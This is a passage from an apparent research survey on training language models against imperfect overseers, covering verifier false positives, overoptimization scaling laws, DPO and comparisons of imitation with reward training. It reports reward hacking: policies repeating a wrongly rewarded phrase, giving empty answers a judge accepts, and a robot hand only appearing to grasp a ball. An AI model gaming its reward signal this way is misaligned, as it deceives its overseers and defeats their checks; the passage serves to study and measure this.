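If the overseer wrongly rewards a phrase that tends to appear in good work, the phrase becomes more common as the policy improves, even if it starts out fairly rare. Soon every output contains the phrase and gets full marks, so progress stops. A wrongly rewarded phrase that tends to appear in bad work ruins training if it is common enough at the start. When the phrase was "reason step by", for example, the policy ended up repeating its instructions over and over. If such a phrase is rarer, the policy can shift to correct answers before the false rewards reinforce the phrase.

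All 51 phrases appeared in at least 5% of the starting policy's outputs, so these results may not extend to much rarer triggers. Harder triggers did less damage in another of the experiments, where the overseer accepted any output within a certain length range. The false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the main effect was slower training. The policy exploited the rule more when the range was near 300 tokens, the length its answers converged to under a perfect overseer.

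A false positive also has to be reliable to be exploited. When "python" produced the false reward only 80% of the time, training slowed down but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit it, probably because an honest attempt eventually succeeds more than half the time and so yields a higher average reward than the trigger.

The same flaw can be disastrous for one policy and harmless for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the overseer had no flaw. Whether a policy exploits a flaw also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs against a language-model judge on mathematics problems. Five of the policies collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

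### Rewarded mistakes that do not spread

Real software tests also have persistent false positives, since a wrong program that passes them once will pass them every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on the effects of these errors. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks, using either the usual tests (about three per task) or a different set (about 105 per task), with five runs of 400 steps for each set.

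The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups finished only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. An audit of all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the larger test set found that 48% were wrong. The policy was therefore rewarded for some buggy programs, but the share of buggy programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model had already produced the same wrong outputs. Two other small models gave similar results. Larger models or much longer runs might behave differently.

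Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accepted errors become a larger share of the answers that an overseer accepts. They assume that the overseer accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Then $q$ grows if and only if

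$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when a change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the gradients stay the same, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely.

Suppose there is one answer of each kind, each with its own parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so the share of accepted errors grows only if it is already above one half. Language models use the same parameters for many answers, which lets rarer errors spread too. This may help explain why training in Zhang's experiment amplified "python", which earned a reward on every problem, but not the bugs, since each buggy program earned a reward on one task.

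### Harmless and helpful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises. The policy it analyzes works like the one in the example of the three news summaries. If the outputs share no features, the push on each is again its probability times the difference between its score and the current average.

An error is usually harmless if the output still scores below the starting average. If the average is 0.5 and the overseer gives a bad answer 0.2 instead of 0, training still makes that answer less likely, and keeps doing so because the average only rises. The exceptions are when the overseer underrates the best output, and when an output is so similar to high-scoring ones that training makes it more likely along with them.

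Errors on very improbable outputs also matter little, because the push from training is proportional to the output's probability. This holds even when training uses exact gradients, which account for every possible output, so the reason isn't just that training fails to sample these outputs.

Some errors even help. Suppose the best answer starts at 1%, a mediocre answer at 90% and a bad one at 9%. Shang and colleagues' simulations give such answers true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The table compares the pushes from these rewards with the pushes when the overseer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1:

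| Answer | Starting probability | Push with correct scores | Push when the overseer underrates the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.004 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 90% | +0.144 | −0.018 |
| Bad | 9% | −0.148 | −0.002 |

With correct scores, training pushes the mediocre answer up 40 times as hard as the best one, and the mediocre answer soon crowds the best one out, the same detour that *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* describes. Nearly every output then gets the same score, so the policy learns very slowly. With the mistaken score, training pushes up only the best answer.

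Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer's starting probability, $p$, is small enough. The time needed to get close to the highest true reward is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with correct scores, and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ when the overseer underrates the mediocre answer. Ignoring constants, however, these bounds differ only by a factor of about three when $p$ is one in a million.

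The result also depends on how the mediocre answer relates to the best one. If they share features, learning the mediocre answer doesn't necessarily delay learning the best one, and if they are extremely similar, it may be a necessary step. If their features conflict, the policy may never reach the best answer.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could leave the policy following only that one, while the policy learned both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. But the stricter reward works only if the policy sometimes gets everything right. If it almost never does, starting with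 partial credit can work better.

Two kinds of error are harmful in this analysis. One is giving a bad output a higher score than the best output, as with the worthless answer. The other is giving a middling score to a bad output that the policy is more likely to produce than the best one. The policy would still learn to produce the best output eventually, but it can keep producing the bad one for a long time first, just as it can with a mediocre answer that is scored correctly.

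### How long does rarity protect against an error?

Shang and colleagues also give a bound on how rare errors must be to have almost no effect. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all outputs that the overseer scores wrongly, $\Delta$ the size of the largest error, and $B$ the length of the longest vector of output features. Suppose the starting policy's total probability of producing anything in $\mathcal{Z}$ satisfies

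$$\pi_{\theta_0}(\mathcal{Z}) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

Then up to training time $T$, the policy trained on the flawed scores and the one trained on the true reward differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Training time here is roughly the number of steps multiplied by their size.

Suppose $B=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the error is the largest possible on a scale from −1 to 1, $\Delta=2$. The total starting probability of the wrongly scored outputs can then be at most about one in 2.2 million for $T=1$, and about one in 49 billion for $T=2$. Each further unit of training time lowers this limit by a factor of 22,000.

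This partly answers Wei Dai's worry that long training will eventually find every flaw in an overseer. In a run of fixed length, a sufficiently rare flaw has almost no effect, even if exploiting it would earn an extremely high reward. But this protection runs out quickly as training continues, and the theorem does not establish what happens afterward. The theorem also counts all the overseer's errors together, so thousands of rare flaws could exceed the limit even if none would do so alone. It covers only gradient training on a single input, not best-of-$n$.

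### Why accuracy is a poor guide

The usual measures would rank Egashira and colleagues' two most extreme overseers in the wrong order. The one that accepted "python" made few mistakes on the starting policy's outputs, yet it ruined training. The one that rejected English was at first wrong about nearly every correct answer, so $J$ was close to zero, but it only delayed training. They also tested an overseer that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Restricting it to one side halved the range in which it made mistakes but made the results worse, probably because training then pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

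A reward model's accuracy is also a weak predictor of RLHF results. Developers usually measure accuracy as how often the model ranks the better of two outputs higher. *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between this accuracy and RLHF results on three benchmarks. A measure that also accounted for the reasoning behind each judgment had correlations above 0.92, but the comparison included reward models that the paper proposed.

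Shang and colleagues used their own theory to try to improve the measure. Their version does not count a wrong ranking if all the worse outputs score below the policy's average, since training would make those outputs less likely anyway. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help.

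The method of optimization also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model works for best-of-$n$. For RLHF, the result also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models. The paper cites work by Razin and colleagues showing that the spread of a reward model's scores over the policy's outputs matters too. If the scores are nearly the same, the updates to the policy are tiny, even when the ranking is perfect.

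A policy can improve when the scores carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may have amplified a useful habit that Qwen already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark's questions before. In either case, a developer who judged the overseer by the policy's progress would have greatly overrated the overseer.

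Moya and colleagues prove that a training record containing only the overseer's verdicts looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. Finding the errors therefore requires other information, such as a stricter check of some accepted answers. Zhang ran such a check before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the starting policy and counting those that passed the usual tests but failed the larger set. The counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but they did not predict the damage, which was close to zero.

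## How far can an imperfect reward be pushed before results get worse?

Optimizing a flawed score can improve a policy for a while and then make it worse. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this turning point in detail.

### A model in place of people

Gao and colleagues' gold model, the stand-in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, always labeling the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues used about 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the rest to test them. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and one point is one standard deviation.

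With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Individual questions did not always follow this pattern. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 draws, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 draws, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score above 0.48.

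### Two laws and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so $d$ behaves like a distance. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score $R$ follows

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning respectively. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty.) The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A higher $\alpha$ means a larger gain from each bit of optimization, and a higher $\beta$ means that the gain runs out sooner. In terms of Goodhart's law, Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to the extremal kind.

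The researchers chose both formulas by trial and error. They settled on the one for best-of-$n$ after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

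$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so we can work out the gold score for any number of draws:

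| Draws | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The peak is fairly flat, so drawing 1,000 outputs instead of 147 wastes a lot of computation but loses only 5% of the gain. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak's distance.

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at about 0.90, where $d$ is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. It falls to 0.39 at a divergence of 100 and to zero at about 148.

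Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it, so the same divergence reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Best-of-$n$ searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the policy from the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold score curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

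Optimizing an imperfect proxy can produce patterns other than a rise and fall in results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the outputs correctly, so drawing more outputs to choose from can't make the average result worse. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which results can improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover.

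### What moves the peak

Policies could be optimized further against larger reward models before the gold score fell. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, a small reduction can move the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gold score there from 0.90 to 1.55.

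More comparisons also helped, but only past about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, whereas training on 8,000 different ones did. Gao and colleagues could not find as tidy a relationship for the amount of data as for model size.

A larger, more capable policy may not exploit a reward model's flaws any sooner than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but it had started out better. These results cover only two sizes, which are too few to establish a trend.

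A KL penalty acted like early stopping. The policy settled at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence its gold score was no higher than in a run without the penalty. Its proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### The predicted gain from retraining

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons of the policy's new outputs and retrain the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict how much this would help. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round then adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$ to the gold score, and all $k$ rounds together add

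$$d\left(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\right).$$

The benefit of retraining is therefore $\beta d\log k$. In the reinforcement learning example, using four rounds instead of one would add 1.24 points at the old peak, for a total of 2.14. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the tenth round adds much less than the second.

The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail for very large $k$, because the predicted gain has no upper limit.

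In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds of retraining on all the comparisons collected so far, the gold score stayed positive. The improvements leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

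The formula predicts diminishing returns, but this result only partly supports it, because the most reliable version of the experiment returned to the original policy at the start of every round, so the distances did not add up. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula assumes. That policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A fresh reward model corrects the scores, but the policy may by then be too narrow to produce the outputs that would now score well.

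### Do the curves hold for people?

The gold model's preferences are correct by definition in these experiments, so Gao and colleagues measured the harm from a reward model mispredicting its labelers, but not the harm from labelers misjudging outputs. They regard this as their main limitation. They mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. This would have counted as success under a gold score based on that feedback.

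*AlpacaFarm* (2023) repeated the measurement with human labels and human judges. It trained a reward model on crowdworkers' comparisons of outputs from a 7-billion-parameter policy. Crowdworkers then compared the optimized policies' outputs with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate still rose and then fell as the reward model's score increased, whether the method was PPO, best-of-$n$, or training on the best of many outputs. But any taste the crowdworkers shared would still count as quality in this test, and they did prefer longer answers.

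The decline did not appear when GPT-4 was the only labeler and judge. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the crowdworkers. A single label disagreed with the majority of three others 10% of the time for GPT-4 and 35% of the time for people. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to overoptimize. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent and the gold score still fell.

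The same curve appears when a language model does the scoring. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's scores for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell about 22 points from their peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the judge would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

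The stronger judge could still have errors that grow as the policy changes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true reward can be computed exactly by a program, the checker. Training on the exact reward for 150 steps raised the true reward from 0.731 to 0.871 on average. Training on a degraded version of the checker lowered the true reward to 0.667, while the reward computed by the degraded checker was 0.940. The policy had changed how it cited evidence but not how long its answers were, so a developer who watched only for longer answers would have missed the change.

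### Training on preferences without a reward model

Developers can skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, DPO. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. Solving that formula for the score gives

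$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

A policy therefore implies a score for every output, based on how much more likely the output has become. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for all outputs to an input. It cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences, which depends only on differences between scores. What remains is a loss for the policy itself:

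$$L(\theta) = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over pairs in which the overseer chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$. Training raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

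The value of $\beta$ determines how far the policy has to move. Suppose the policy should reflect a 73% preference, which corresponds to a lead of one point. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio of the chosen output's probability to the rejected one's must grow to about 7 times its starting value. At $\beta = 0.1$, it must grow to about 22,000 times its starting value.

DPO lies between imitation and reward optimization. As in imitation, the policy learns from a fixed collection of outputs and doesn't have to produce any of its own. But as in reward optimization, the overseer judges outputs, and training makes the rejected ones less likely. With enough data, DPO also ends at the same policy as reward optimization with a KL penalty. If the collection includes reports with invented sources, and the reviewer who never checks citations prefers them, DPO makes such reports more likely. But if the collection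 has no such reports, nothing in the training data shows that the reviewer would have accepted them.

DPO can overoptimize even when the collection is clean, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Policies with weak penalties often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

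The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point, and its win rate began to decline almost at once. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with one that aims for a fixed lead. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the law for best-of-$n$, both described the win rates well, so we can't tell from these data which of the two is right.

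In ordinary RLHF, the policy produces unusual outputs, and the reward model may score them too highly. DPO never scores a new output, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point to how little the loss constrains the policy, since it depends only on the outputs in the comparisons, a minute fraction of all possible outputs. Suppose there are three possible answers, and two judges disagree about the first two, so that each wins once. The loss is then lowest whenever training has changed both probabilities by the same factor. The policy can split its probability evenly between the two, or move nearly all of it to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

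An overseer can therefore lose control of a policy without rewarding anything bad. When training lowers the total probability of known outputs, other outputs must become more likely, and the comparisons may not determine which ones.

In online DPO, the policy keeps writing new pairs for a judge to compare, which brings the method closer to reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used it to train policies to write stories. The judges were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the gold model had 32 billion. Larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered directly led to a higher peak score from the gold model in seven of eight comparisons.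 The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

Policy size mattered more for Raychev and colleagues than for Gao and colleagues. With a reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The two smallest policies were still near their peaks when training ended at about step 460. These results don't directly conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who measured optimization in KL divergence rather than training steps, because a larger policy might diverge faster per step.

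A high gold rating did not guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy at its peak had the same opening line. A different model compared the best stories from both kinds of judge and chose those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

### How much improvement can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If the overseer has made $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as

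$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Improvement is limited by either the number of comparisons or how far optimization can move the policy, whichever is smaller. Increasing the other is wasted.

In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses suitable. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so on average it gets the mean. They prove that no policy can beat the mean by more than

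$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof derives one limit from the budget and another from the data. The budget limits the gain even when every reward is known exactly. Roughly, a policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ can concentrate on the best one in $e^K$ of the starting policy's choices. In a normal distribution, those lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ above the mean. The exact argument uses a standard inequality between averages and KL divergence, which bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Minimizing this bound over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

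The bound from the data applies even to a policy with an unlimited budget. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about any others, so choosing an uncompared response yields only the mean on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best suitable response among those compared. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are suitable, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The 1 inside the logarithm allows for the case in which no compared response is suitable.

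Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and a proxy that achieve the same growth rate, up to a constant factor. Random labeling errors change the constant but not the rate.

The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, which appears in a logarithm inside a square root. With $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.17 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it to only 4.69. The limit levels off but never falls, so the theorem explains why gains run out but not why results get worse. Results can get worse only if the proxy is worse than the best one that the comparisons allow.

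To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, tried best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score. They also tried reweighting the same responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

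For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well over this range, at 99.0%, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root.

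The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise by drawing labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still accounted for about 95 to 96% of the variation, although $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The reversals were random and were most likely when two responses had similar gold scores, so the result doesn't extend to labelers with a consistent bias.

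The result implies that a developer should increase the budget $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$. With a smaller budget, the policy misses some of the possible improvement, and with a larger one it risks overoptimization. The divergence of best-of-$n$ is about $\log n - 1$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify up to ten times as many draws. The constructed example guarantees only about three times as many, because it replaces $M$ with its square root. Developers also don't know $p$, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

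Aouad and colleagues tested selection and reweighting, and left policy training and human preferences to future work. The rule may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which needs far more divergence for the same gain. Even 100 million comparisons would give a $\log M$ of only about 18, while Wolf and colleagues' single-round policies did not collapse until their divergence reached about 200. A developer who capped the divergence of such a run at $\log(pM)$ might stop it long before results peaked.

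## What happened when the same task was trained both ways?

Several research teams have trained one policy only by imitation and another with rewards on the same task, and the rewarded policy usually performed better. It is harder to say how much of its lead came from the rewards, because the two policies often differed in other ways too.

### Copying Reddit users or satisfying hired labelers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The imitating models learned to copy the short summaries that users had written of their own posts. For the rewarded models, the researchers hired labelers to compare pairs of summaries and fitted a reward model to about 65,000 of these comparisons. They then trained an imitating model against this reward model, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

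Labelers compared each model's summaries with the users' own summaries. They preferred those of a rewarded model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, but those of an imitating model ten times its size 43% of the time. The rewarded models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the rewarded model's lead over the imitating one. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the rewarded model's summaries to the users' summaries about 65% of the time.

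Stiennon and colleagues blame part of the gap on the imitation loss, which doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and which teaches the model to reproduce bad summaries along with good ones. The imitating model's probabilities were also a poor guide to quality. When both summaries in a pair came from a rewarded model, the imitating model gave the labelers' choice a higher probability no more than half the time, while the reward models scored it higher 62% of the time.

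However, the two kinds of model had different overseers. The imitating models learned from Reddit users, while the rewarded models learned from paid labelers whom the researchers had trained. Labelers also judged the outcome. A fair test would have required the labelers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for a model to imitate, which Stiennon and colleagues considered too expensive. Their result therefore shows that training with rewards can beat imitating mediocre demonstrations.

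They also saw the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues later measured in detail. Using an earlier reward model, they weakened the KL penalty step by step and asked labelers to judge the resulting policies. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

### The same labelers and the same number of labels

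Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, came closest to testing both versions of amplification. The task was to summarize whole novels, each of which took labelers over 12 hours to read. A program split each book into passages, and a model summarized every passage. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, repeating the process until a single summary remained.

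At the higher levels, labelers read the model's summaries instead of the book, which made them a simple amplified overseer. Some wrote the next summary for the model to imitate. Others compared two of the model's attempts, and a reward model learned from their choices. Unlike in iterated amplification, the program split the task in a fixed way, and no model learned to summarize a book in one step.

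For the final test, labelers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The rewarded models did significantly better than the imitating one at 175 billion parameters, but the gap was smaller at 6 billion. Human summaries were still much better on average. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6.

The rewarded models had learned from many more labels, so Wu and colleagues ran a second comparison with equal numbers of labels. They used a 6-billion-parameter model and passages from early in the books. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as many labels, the model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat the one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

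This is strong evidence for rewards, because the same labelers produced both kinds of data. Comparisons also took less time. A labeler needed about 6.5 minutes for a demonstration, including reading time, and 1.8 minutes for a comparison. The winning mixture therefore took about 1,400 hours of work, compared with 2,200 for the 20,000 demonstrations. A comparison carries far less information than a written summary, yet comparisons improved the model more once it had learned the basics.

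Rewarding the model at every level of the tree produced book summaries no better than rewarding it only on the first group of passages and their combined summary. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug. One possible cause is that labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. If so, an amplified overseer gives a weaker training signal when its helpers do poor work.

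Helpers' mistakes can also go unnoticed. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. Labelers at the next level judged a summary only against the text in front of them, so they would have accepted the proposal as fact. This problem affects demonstrations as much as comparisons.

### Is another demonstration worth as much as another reward?

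More recently, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. In *Agent-R²*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to produce office documents such as reports and spreadsheets. The model first imitated Claude Opus 4.5 on 3,000 tasks. It then attempted 1,000 further tasks during reinforcement learning, and another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, scored the finished files against a checklist for each task.

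On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the untrained model scored 32.4%. Training it to imitate Claude on 3,000 tasks raised the score to 45.3%. From there, imitation on an extra 1,000 tasks raised the score only to 45.5%, while reinforcement learning on an extra 1,000 tasks raised it to 51.0%.

This comparison matches the number of tasks but not the amount of computation, because reinforcement learning tries each task several times. Some of the gain also came from producing a file more often, and the lead shrank to 4.1 points when each model could retry up to twice after failing to produce one.

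Claude, the demonstrator and overseer, scored 72.6%, far above both the imitating model and the rewarded one. The rewards helped a small model that, like the block-stacking robot in *Against mimicry*, could not copy its overseer well.

In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain on a coding task. Given a description of a bug, their agent had to write a test that fails on the faulty program and passes on the corrected one. It succeeded 22.2% of the time before training, 39.6% after imitating a stronger model, and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 5,000 to 10,000 brought diminishing returns.

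But the rewards contained information that the demonstrations lacked. Tao and colleagues kept a demonstration if its test failed on the faulty program, without checking whether it passed on the corrected one. The reward depended on that check and on how well the test distinguished good repairs from bad ones. Imitation might have done better if they had filtered the demonstrations by the same standard.

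In other studies, the two stages use such different amounts of data that we can learn little about the methods by comparing them. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that judges coding agents' work. Its developers used 91.3% of their data for reinforcement learning and the rest for imitation.

### Rewards without demonstrations

All these experiments compare imitation with imitation plus rewards, because the rewarded policy started from one trained by imitation. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, also tried training with rewards almost alone. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model grade-school math problems and trained one version to imitate people's step-by-step solutions.

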